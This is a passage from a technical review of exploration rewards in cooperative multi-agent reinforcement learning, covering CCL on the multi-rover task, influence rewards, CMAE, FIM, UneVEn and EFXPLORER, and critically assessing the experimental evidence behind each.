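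Teammates still affect the reward indirectly. An agent's own observation may include sensor readings of its teammates, so "rare" can mean a rare arrangement of the team as well as a rare place. Teammates' observations also help set the radius. When they vary with the agent's own, the joint neighbours tend to be closer and the counts reflect finer differences. This can slightly raise the average reward, because softplus curves upwards. Two steps with rewards of 1.564 and 0.235 average 0.90, compared with 0.69 for two steps with equal counts. But this is only a weak, indirect incentive to coordinate.

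The CCL reward also differs from an ordinary entropy bonus when an agent stays put. Under the per-agent entropy reward, which uses the same formula as RE3, an agent whose observation stays constant soon earns nothing because its nearest neighbours are at distance zero. Under the CCL reward as printed, it earns ln 2, or 0.693, at every step. It earns more by alternating between a common and a rare observation (1.80 instead of 1.39 over two steps, with the counts in the first table), but this advantage shrinks as the rare observation becomes familiar.

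The paper doesn't link to any code, so readers can't check whether the program follows the printed steps. If it departs from them, for example by counting joint neighbours, the experiments may still test the formula. As printed, the method is closer to a novelty reward for individual agents than to a reward for coordinated observations.

### The rover task

Most of the experiments use the multi-rover task, which the same laboratory has studied for years. A team of rovers moves around a flat area with several points of interest, or sites. A rover observes a site by coming within a set radius of it, but the team is rewarded only if enough rovers observe the site at the same time. The required number is called the coupling factor. If it is 5, a team with four rovers at a site gets no reward and no sign that it was close to succeeding.

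In the version that Aydeniz and colleagues described in 2023, each rover has eight sensors. In each quarter of the rover's surroundings, one sensor detects sites and another detects other rovers. Each sensor has a limited range and reports only the strongest signal, so a rover can't tell one nearby teammate from three in the same quarter. The team's score is the total value of the sites it has observed divided by the total value of all sites. If there are two sites, worth 2 and 5, observing only the second gives a score of 5/7, or about 0.71.

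At least one earlier method could already handle high coupling factors. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) introduced MERL, in which each agent learns from its own reward while an evolutionary algorithm selects whole teams by their shared score. The paper compared MERL with other methods at coupling factors of 1, 3 and 7. The other methods deteriorated quickly beyond 3, while MERL could still learn above 6.

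 That method gave each rover a reward for approaching the nearest site, which requires telling it where the sites are.

Aydeniz and colleagues replaced this reward with one for novel observations. They recorded each sensor reading as 1 if the sensor detected anything and 0 otherwise, and gave a rover a reward of 1/c for an observation it had made c times in the current episode. When a rover was at a site, they multiplied the reward by the site's value. In one experiment, 15 rovers had to observe six sites with a coupling factor of 5. Rovers that headed for the nearest site got stuck near the middle and averaged a score of 0.05, while rovers rewarded for novel observations averaged 0.40.

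Their explanation, almost the opposite of the later argument for CCL, was that near-uniform coverage of the sites makes it more likely that enough rovers will be at the same site at once. *Entropy Maximization in High Dimensional Multiagent State Spaces* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2023) then replaced counts with a nearest-neighbour estimate of per-agent entropy. With 32 sensors per rover, its teams of eight did better than the count-based teams at every coupling factor tested, up to 7, but with eight sensors per rover, counting worked better.

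### Experiments with CCL

Aydeniz and colleagues dropped the evolutionary algorithm for the CCL experiments. They trained every team with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO with centralised training and decentralised execution. They compared three rewards: CCL, per-agent entropy, and a mixture of the two. In the rover task, the mixture pays

team reward + V × (CCL reward + α × per-agent entropy reward),

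where V is the value of a site that the rover is observing and α sets the weight of entropy. The team reward arrives only at the end of an episode. Each comparison used ten runs.

| Task | Agents | Agents needed at once | Per-agent entropy | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers, two distant sites | 6, 8 or 10 | 3, 4 or 5 | Moderate scores | Higher at every coupling factor |
| Rovers, one distant site | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | Failed to observe the site | High scores |
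| Three particle tasks | 3, against 1 opponent | No fixed number | Lower scores | Higher in all three |

The task with one site is harder than the coupling factor alone suggests, because every rover has to be there. Suppose each rover is independently at the site a tenth of the time. With a coupling factor of 3, enough rovers are there at one step in 1,000 if the team has three rovers, and at one step in 63 if it has six. With a coupling factor of 5, enough are there at one step in 100,000 with five rovers and about one in 600 with ten.

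In the particle tasks, simple moving discs play against an opponent that is also learning. In predator-prey, three slow agents chase a faster one around obstacles. In keep-away, the agents try to reach a landmark while the opponent pushes them away from it. In physical deception, they try to get close to a landmark while keeping the opponent far away. These tasks reward teamwork, but they lack the rover task's rule that partial cooperation earns nothing.

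Adding per-agent entropy to CCL often sped up learning, especially early in training, and sometimes raised final scores. The advantage was smaller in the rover task with one site. Aydeniz and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.1 and 1. The best value was 0.5 in tasks where per-agent entropy alone had done moderately well, and 0.1 in tasks where it had failed. Individual variety therefore seems to help most when there are several ways to earn a reward. Every mixture kept CCL at full weight, so these tests don't show how much CCL a team needs.

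### Concentration or less duplicated effort?

The results are good evidence that CCL beat this version of per-agent entropy in these tasks, but much weaker evidence that concentrating on the coordinated region caused the improvement.

Aydeniz and colleagues support their explanation with heat maps of where the rovers went. Under per-agent entropy, the rovers cluster in the same areas. The researchers describe the coverage under CCL as broader and more balanced, but one would expect the same if the rovers had merely stopped duplicating each other's visits, which mixture entropy rewards. The maps also add up visits by all rovers over time, so they can't show whether several rovers were at a site together. A direct test of the explanation would have to measure total correlation, or the share of time that enough rovers spend close together.

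The heat maps also come from late in training. The first ones date from iteration 160, after each team had practised for about 3,840 episodes. A team that had already found the site would go there for the team's reward, so movement towards it partly reflects successful learning, not just exploration.

The comparisons leave the same question open. None of the teams maximised joint or mixture entropy, and none had agents that were rewarded for influencing their teammates. A team that maximised mixture entropy would have been the most useful comparison, because it would have shown how much a team can gain just by dividing up the territory.

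The two main rewards also measured distance differently, with per-agent entropy using the agents' raw observations and CCL using four-number random codes. The choice of features alone can change where agents go. Running per-agent entropy on the same codes would have separated that effect from the effect of the reward.

The multiplier V raises a further problem in the rover task. The printed CCL reward gives a rover 0.693 per step when its observation doesn't change. If the rover is at a site worth 5, and the multiplier applies for as long as it stays there, this becomes 3.47 per step, while the total team reward for observing a single site is only 1. The older count-based reward would give the rover 5, then 2.5, then 1.67, and so on for waiting at the same site, and per-agent entropy would soon give it nothing.

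With one site and a coupling factor equal to the size of the team, rovers that each go to the site and wait there will complete the task without coordinating. This could explain why CCL succeeded where per-agent entropy failed. Whether it does depends on details that Aydeniz and colleagues don't report, including whether the per-agent entropy team also had the multiplier and the value of the site, since the multiplier had no effect if the site was worth 1.

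An earlier experiment by Aydeniz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Rovers trained only on the value of the sites learned slowly and ended up no better than rovers that headed for the nearest site. Rovers rewarded for novelty alone did better, and those rewarded for novelty multiplied by value did much better still. But that environment had nine sites, so rovers could fail to meet by waiting at different ones, which cannot happen with a single site.

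The particle tasks are cleaner evidence on this point because they used no multiplier. CCL still did better in all three, which suggests that the multiplier doesn't explain all of its advantage. The results don't show whether the improvement came from coordination, the different codes or the form of the reward.

Per-agent entropy failed in the one-site task, but Aydeniz and colleagues had earlier made it work with eight rovers and a coupling factor of 7. Their environment had nine sites, and an evolutionary algorithm could keep any team that happened to succeed. The failure therefore applies to one combination of task and training method, and per-agent entropy can still be enough for tightly coupled tasks under other conditions.

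### Larger teams

Aydeniz and colleagues acknowledge that density estimates become less accurate as the team grows, which may make CCL less effective. Their largest team had ten rovers and a joint embedding of 40 numbers. This is more than the 24 to 32 that Aydeniz and colleagues recommended in 2023, when they warned that Euclidean distances can become uninformative in high dimensions.

The problem arises from the shared radius. Suppose there are n agents whose codes are independent and evenly spread, the memory holds 50 steps, and k is 3. A neighbourhood that contains 3/50 of the joint embeddings then contains roughly (3/50)^(1/n) of each agent's own codes.

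| Agents | Own past codes within the radius, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 38 |

With ten agents, about three quarters of an agent's past observations count as similar to its current one. The two counts in step 5 will then usually be close, so the reward will stay near 0.69 whatever the agent does. Taking the larger of two distances as the radius makes this worse. The radius can stay smaller if the agents' observations depend strongly on each other, but a team usually has to explore before they do.

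Counting joint neighbours, as the formula requires, would create a different problem when the dependence is strong. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that common nearest-neighbour estimates need exponentially more samples as the dependence gets stronger. For two quantities, k = 1 and an error of at most 0.1 nats, the proven minimum is about 20 samples if the true mutual information is 3 nats, 370 if it is 6 and 20,000 if it is 10. In the paper's tests, the number needed was higher.

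This is because these methods treat the points in each neighbourhood as evenly spread. When one quantity almost determines the other, the points lie along a thin line and most of the neighbourhood is empty. Gao and colleagues reduce the error by fitting a smaller, tilted box around the points. Their result concerns mutual information, so it doesn't apply directly to the difference between two likelihoods, but estimates of both rely on the same assumption. An episode in the rover task provides at most 50 samples, and consecutive samples are similar. A corrected CCL reward would therefore have to make its finest distinctions in the coordinated region, where nearest-neighbour estimates are least reliable.

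## Other ways to steer a team, and the risk of too much coordination

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer intended the CCL reward to draw a team towards joint states in which the agents' observations depend on each other. Some other methods target states in which one agent can change what happens to another, and others target a small part of the joint state that the team has neglected. All of these methods concentrate a team's exploration, so any of them can concentrate it on the wrong states.

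### Influence on a teammate

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that rewards an agent for affecting its teammate. The paper's simplest task, called pass, takes place in a 30-by-30 grid with two rooms, a door between them and a switch in each room. Two agents start in the left room, and the team earns a reward only when both have reached the right room. The door is open only while an agent stands on a switch. One agent therefore has to stand on the first switch while the other goes through, and the other must then stand on the second switch to let its teammate follow.

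Their first method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), gives agent 1 the reward

ln [ p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ].

Here s and a are the agents' current states and actions, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. The numerator is the probability of that next state given both agents' states and actions, and the denominator is its probability given only agent 2's state and action. Unlike total correlation, this reward is zero for two agents that happen to walk side by side, because each agent's next position follows from its own position and action.

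Suppose agent 2 tries to walk through the door, and agent 1 has been on the switch in 10 percent of such attempts. If agent 1 is on the switch now, agent 2 is certain to get through and agent 1 earns a reward of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. If agent 1 is elsewhere, agent 2 stays where it is and agent 1 earns ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. While agent 2 is far from the door, agent 1 earns nothing for standing on the switch.

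These figures reverse as the team improves. Once agent 1 holds the door open in 90 percent of attempts, it earns 0.11 for opening the door and 2.30 for leaving it shut, because a shut door is now the less expected outcome. EITI rewards any influence on a teammate, including getting in its way.

The second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), takes account of whether the influence is worth having. Apart from a term for agent 2's own curiosity reward, agent 1 earns

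γ (1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂)) V₂(s′),

where V₂(s′) is the total reward, including rewards for curiosity, that agent 2 expects from the next joint state onwards. Suppose this value is 10 beyond the door and 1 in front of it, and γ is close to 1.

| Attempts in which agent 1 is on the switch | EITI, door open | EITI, door shut | EDTI, door open | EDTI, door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
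| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With these values, EDTI favours opening the door until agent 1 opens it in about 91 percent of attempts. By then the team should be collecting the task's reward regularly.

Wang and colleagues add the influence reward to the team's reward and each agent's own curiosity reward. Over five runs, teams using EITI or EDTI learned the Pass task much more efficiently than teams using the other methods. One competitor is especially relevant to uniform coverage because it encourages the team to try every combination of positions. It controlled both agents as if they were one and rewarded novel joint states. It could also learn the task, but the team's reward began to dominate its behaviour only after 7,000 policy updates. The EITI reward stood out at the switches and the door within 100 updates,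 and the EDTI reward did so within 2,100.

A larger task has four rooms and six pairs of switches and doors, of which only two pairs lead to the goal. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated three doors alike, while EDTI had concentrated on the useful pairs and performed better. Another task, push-box, requires two agents to push a heavy box to a wall, and the box moves only when both push in the same direction at once. The competing methods struggled to earn any reward. Teams with an influence reward, which gave them an incentive to move the box long before it reached the wall, did considerably better.

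That incentive weakens as the coupling factor rises. If the box moved only when five agents pushed, no agent could influence it until four others were already pushing, so the influence reward would be almost as rare as the task reward. In the rover task used to test CCL, the rovers only have to observe the same site together, which EITI doesn't reward because they needn't affect each other's movements to do it. *PIMAEX* (2025) proposes a more general influence reward that includes Wang and colleagues' and also allows agents to influence each other by communicating.

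### A shared goal in a small part of the joint state

In push-box, the reward depends only on where the box is. A 15-by-15 grid with two agents and a box has about 11 million joint states, but only 225 positions for the box. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this observation in a method called CMAE. It keeps visit counts for small projections of the joint state, such as the horizontal position of the box alone, and then works as follows:

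1. For each projection, divide the entropy of the visits by its maximum, which gives a number η between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a projection at random, with probability proportional to e^(−η), so that unevenly covered projections are more likely.
3. Draw a batch of joint states from past experience and make the one with the lowest count in that projection the goal for the whole team.
4. Train a separate set of exploration policies to reach this goal.
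5. From time to time, add projections that combine the chosen one with one more number from the joint state.

CMAE therefore still aims for even coverage, but of a few quantities at a time. The preference in step 2 is mild, because an unexplored projection is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as an evenly covered one.

Liu and colleagues show why a shared goal helps. Suppose two agents each have ten actions, so there are 100 joint actions. The agents need 519 attempts on average to try every joint action if they choose at random, but only 100 if they always agree on the least-tried one. If the reward depends on only one agent's action, exploring each agent's actions separately reduces the number of attempts from the order of 100 to the order of 10.

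On pass, push-box and the four-room task, teams trained with CMAE succeeded in every test after 3 million environment steps. Ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a bonus for rare states, EITI and EDTI all scored zero. The EITI and EDTI scores seem to contradict the earlier result, even though Liu and colleagues ran the published code. But Wang and colleagues plot results against policy updates, not environment steps. Each update may use many steps, so EITI and EDTI may need more than 3 million.

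In simulated StarCraft battles with a reward only at the end, the success rates were as follows.

| | Three marines on each side | Two marines against one zealot | Three stalkers against five zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAE | 47.7% | 44.3% | 0% |
| QMIX with a bonus for rare states | 11.7% | 19.8% | 0% |
| QMIX | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first figure had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over five runs. When Liu and colleagues made CMAE explore the full joint state in the same battle, its success rate fell to 9.4 percent. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the choice of projection matters, because the shared goal and the separate exploration policies stayed the same. With frequent rewards, CMAE had little or no advantage in these battles, and in push-box it scored slightly lower than Q-learning.

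Amato is concerned that CMAE may not scale and that building its set of projections takes domain knowledge. For example, the state in the battle against five zealots contains 68 numbers, which gives more than 52,000 projections of up to three numbers each. Winning that battle requires the team to scatter the enemies and attack them one at a time, which is hard to express as a rare value of two or three of those numbers.

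### Formations and focused influence

A team can also explore only its members' positions relative to each other, ignoring where the team is. Three agents on a ring of 20 cells have 8,000 joint states, but only 400 formations if we count just the distances from the first agent to the other two. FoX, which Jo, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards high entropy of formations so that the team tries many of them. It also rewards high mutual information between the formations and the structure of the team. This suits tasks that depend on relative positions. If the reward also requires a particular place, such as meeting in cell 0, a team could try every formation without finding the reward.

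Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested FoX on a task with two boxes, where the agents must push either box to a wall within a time limit. One agent moves a box one cell per step, and two agents pushing together move it two cells. FoX failed, as did QMIX and two other exploration methods. Lee and Han had also worked on FoX, so they knew the method well, but they tuned only the new method and kept the published settings for the others.

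Their new method, FIM, rewards the agents for jointly changing parts of the state that seldom change. For each number d in the state, it calculates how far the team's actions moved that number. It then repeats the calculation with one agent's action replaced by a random one, and adds up the differences over all agents. The total is the team's influence on d. The reward is

Σ_d w_d × influence_d × max(e_d, 1),

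where e_d is a running total of earlier influence on d that slowly fades, and w_d is larger for numbers whose changes have low entropy.

The running total encourages the agents to keep pushing the same box. Suppose only one of an agent's eight actions pushes a box in the right direction. If both agents push the same box, it moves 2 cells. If either agent's action is replaced by a random one, the box moves 1.125 cells on average, so each agent's influence is 0.875 and the team's is 1.75. If each agent pushes a different box, the influence is 0.875 on each box, for the same total. Without the running total, the team would therefore have no reason to prefer pushing the same box. With it, assuming equal weights and a fading factor of 0.99, three steps on the same box earn 10.9, while three steps on separate boxes earn 6.5.

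Park and colleagues found that removing either the running total or the weights made teams fail the task. The weights can be very uneven. In a simulated football task, the entropy of changes was 0.27 for the opposing goalkeeper's position and 0.73 for an attacker's. At the published settings, this gap makes one weight about 100 times the other, so FIM concentrates exploration far more sharply than CMAE.

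In StarCraft battles with a reward only at the end, FIM had the highest success rates of the methods tested. In the battle of three stalkers against five zealots, it reached 60 percent success after 3.24 million steps, while QMIX with frequent, hand-designed rewards took 4.21 million. In a larger battle, FIM took 5.32 million steps and QMIX took 13.05 million. In a cooking game where each agent saw an image-like grid, adding FIM to a standard algorithm raised the score from 195.7 to 218.5.

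FIM measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good. In the StarCraft battles, the agents learned to avoid fighting, so their own health seldom changed and FIM gave changes in it more weight. Park and colleagues regard this as useful because it encourages the agents to fight. But the same term also rewards agents for losing health, which could encourage reckless behaviour in a task where taking damage brought no benefit.

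### Dependence can be bad

The same objection applies to mutual information and total correlation. If one agent varies its actions and another always copies it, both measures are equally high whether matching actions win the game or lose it. If a single joint action is best and the team always takes it, the mutual information is zero, because neither agent's behaviour varies. A reward for dependence would therefore be higher for a team that varies its actions and loses by matching them than for a team that always takes the best joint action.

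*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) therefore maximises the mutual information between the state and the team's joint action for the better joint behaviour the team has found, and minimises it for the worse. In the copying example, the bonus would become a penalty if matching actions led to low returns. But in a task with a sparse reward, every episode before the first success has the same return, so the method can't yet tell better behaviour from worse. EDTI has this problem too, but to a lesser extent, because its value estimate includes curiosity rewards.

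### When agents learn to avoid cooperation

Agents can also find a good joint behaviour and still fail to learn it. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two predators standing next to a prey that doesn't move. Each predator can go left, go right or try to catch the prey. If both try, the team earns r. If only one tries, the team loses p. If neither tries, the team earns nothing.

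Let q be the probability that agent 2 tries to catch the prey. Ignoring later rewards, trying is worth qr − (1 − q)p on average to agent 1, and moving away is worth −qp. Moving therefore looks better whenever

r < p(1/q − 2).

| How often agent 2 tries | Penalty above which moving looks better, if r = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | none |
| 1 in 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.125 |

Agents that choose among the three actions at random each try to catch the prey a third of the time. If the penalty is above 1, agent 1 learns to try less often, which also makes trying look worse to agent 2. Both agents end up moving away, although catching the prey together is the best outcome. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers a safe but worse action because the better one does badly with most of its partner's choices.

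Trying all nine joint actions equally often doesn't solve the problem, because q is then one third and each agent still judges its action by an average over its partner's actions. One attempt in nine succeeds, so an algorithm that stored a separate value for every joint action could learn from the same data that catching together is best. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so VDN and QMIX combine one value per agent instead. VDN adds these values, while QMIX combines them more flexibly but never lowers the total when one agent's value rises.

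Gupta and colleagues argue that exploration methods which try to visit as much of the state-action space as possible make relative overgeneralisation worse. Their method, UneVEn, trains the team on many variants of the task with different rewards and penalties. Some variants have penalties low enough that the team learns to catch the prey together. When the agents explore using what they learned on these variants, each agent's partner tries to catch the prey more often. In terms of the table, q rises until the team can learn the original task too.

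In one test of UneVEn, eight predators hunted three prey. At least three predators had to act together to catch a prey, which earned a reward of 1. With no penalty for failed attempts, VDN, QMIX and several newer methods all learned the task. With a penalty of 0.004, VDN still succeeded. At 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016, only UneVEn succeeded. These penalties are small compared with the reward, but failed attempts far outnumber successful ones early in training. Teams trained with UneVEn at a penalty of 0.004 also coped with penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 without further training.

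UneVEn needs a list of the events that may bring a reward or penalty, and their weights in the target task, so it is unsuitable for a team that knows nothing about its task. A single agent with a target distribution faces the same kind of trade-off, except that its designer specifies promising states instead of related tasks.

In *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration*, Fu, Liu and Zhou (2025) also say that independent exploration worsens relative overgeneralisation, so they reward robots for novel joint observations instead. More recent experiments suggest that there are other remedies, and that one of them may be better.

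### Individual novelty within limits

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) keeps a separate novelty reward for each agent but limits when it can shape behaviour. The limit is meant to stop an exploring agent from disrupting a team that already works well. When an agent does disrupt the team, its teammates receive less reward, adapt to the drop, and may abandon the cooperation they had learned.

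In their method, EFXPLORER, an agent's novelty reward at each step is the distance from its current state to the closest state it has visited earlier in the episode. The distance is learned and reflects how long the agent takes to get from one state to another. The goal is to maximise this novelty on condition that the team's return doesn't fall below that of a reference policy, such as the previous version of the team's own policy. Each agent i has a novelty budget, and at every step the algorithm computes

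min(A, Sᵢ).

A is the advantage of the team's joint action, meaning how much better it is for the task than the reference policy's usual behaviour. Sᵢ is the novelty the agent can still expect in the episode minus its remaining budget. At each step, the agent learns from whichever is smaller. If A is −0.2 and Sᵢ is 0.5, it learns from the task's reward. If A is 0.6 and Sᵢ is −0.1, it learns from novelty. The budget moves towards the novelty of the most exploratory episode whose return beat a running average, so a team generally has to perform well before the method requires more exploration.

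In practice, the condition on the team's return allows exceptions. If A is −0.2 and Sᵢ is −0.5, the agent still learns from novelty even though the action was bad for the task. Some flexibility is useful because a good plan may begin with a step that lowers reward. In a task where four agents push a heavy package, the final score was 1.07 with an adaptive budget and 0.80 with a fixed one, where 0 is the score of a random team and 1 is a chosen reference level.

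The clearest gain came in a simulated battle of five marines against six. Son and colleagues compared EFXPLORER with the usual approach of adding a weighted novelty reward to the team's reward. After 20 million steps the results were:

| | EFXPLORER | Novelty weight 0.1 | Novelty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fighting steps without being outnumbered | 80% | 30% | 22% |

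The second row counts the steps in which the attacking marines matched or outnumbered the enemies within range. EFXPLORER's marines stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time, while those with the larger novelty weight fought separately or split their attacks. This is direct evidence about coordination, which the CCL experiments do not provide.

EFXPLORER's advantage was smaller in a chase and in a task where agents turn a wheel. Its average score over five settings was almost the same as that of weighted novelty over five weights. EFXPLORER learned slightly faster and its results varied less, but it took about 1.7 times as long to train as the standard algorithm it builds on.

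Son and colleagues also compared three kinds of novelty within EFXPLORER. Novelty of an agent's own state worked better than novelty of the joint state or of the agent's observations. They explain that distances between joint states are hard to learn, and that an agent's observations change whenever its teammates do. The finding supports per-agent exploration, but only in tasks where the team can also learn from a reward. Most of their tasks give frequent rewards, for instance for progress towards a goal. In a reward-free phase, the agents would have no performance to protect and nothing would stop them from exploring separately.

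### Matching the method to the task

The methods have done well in different kinds of task.

| Method | Team sizes | Task's reward | Cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITI and EDTI | 2 to 4 | Mostly sparse | Holding a door, pushing a box, attacking together |
| CMAE | 2 or 3 | Sparse | The same door and box tasks, small battles |
| FIM | 2 to 10 | Mostly sparse | Concentrating on one box or enemy at a time |
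| UneVEn | 8 predators | Penalties for failed attempts | Three agents acting at the same moment |
| EFXPLORER | 2 to 10 | Mostly frequent | Staying together in battle, taking turns in a narrow passage |

If agents must split up but still depend on each other, as at a door, evidence supports both influence rewards and shared goals. Mixture entropy also helped in the similar secret-room task, and it needs no model of how agents affect each other. If success depends on one object that the team rarely moves, CMAE and FIM are better suited. If failed cooperation carries a large penalty, the team needs more practice at the cooperative action itself, and broader coverage may not help. If rewards are frequent, it may be best to start without a special exploration method. Amato recommends trying a standard algorithm first and choosing an exploration method to fit the task only if that performs poorly.

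The largest gap in this evidence is how these methods perform at high coupling factors, when many agents must act together. None of these studies varied the coupling factor while keeping the rest of the task the same. CCL's experiments did, but they didn't include influence rewards, CMAE or FIM. Park and colleagues didn't compare FIM with CMAE, EITI or EDTI, although their two-box task is a variant of push-box.

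Like the CCL experiments, these studies do not compare their methods with a team that maximises mixture entropy. The most informative experiment would give all the methods the same features, training algorithm and number of environment steps in a reward-free phase. Each team would then learn two tasks, one that requires the agents to gather and one that requires them to spread out.
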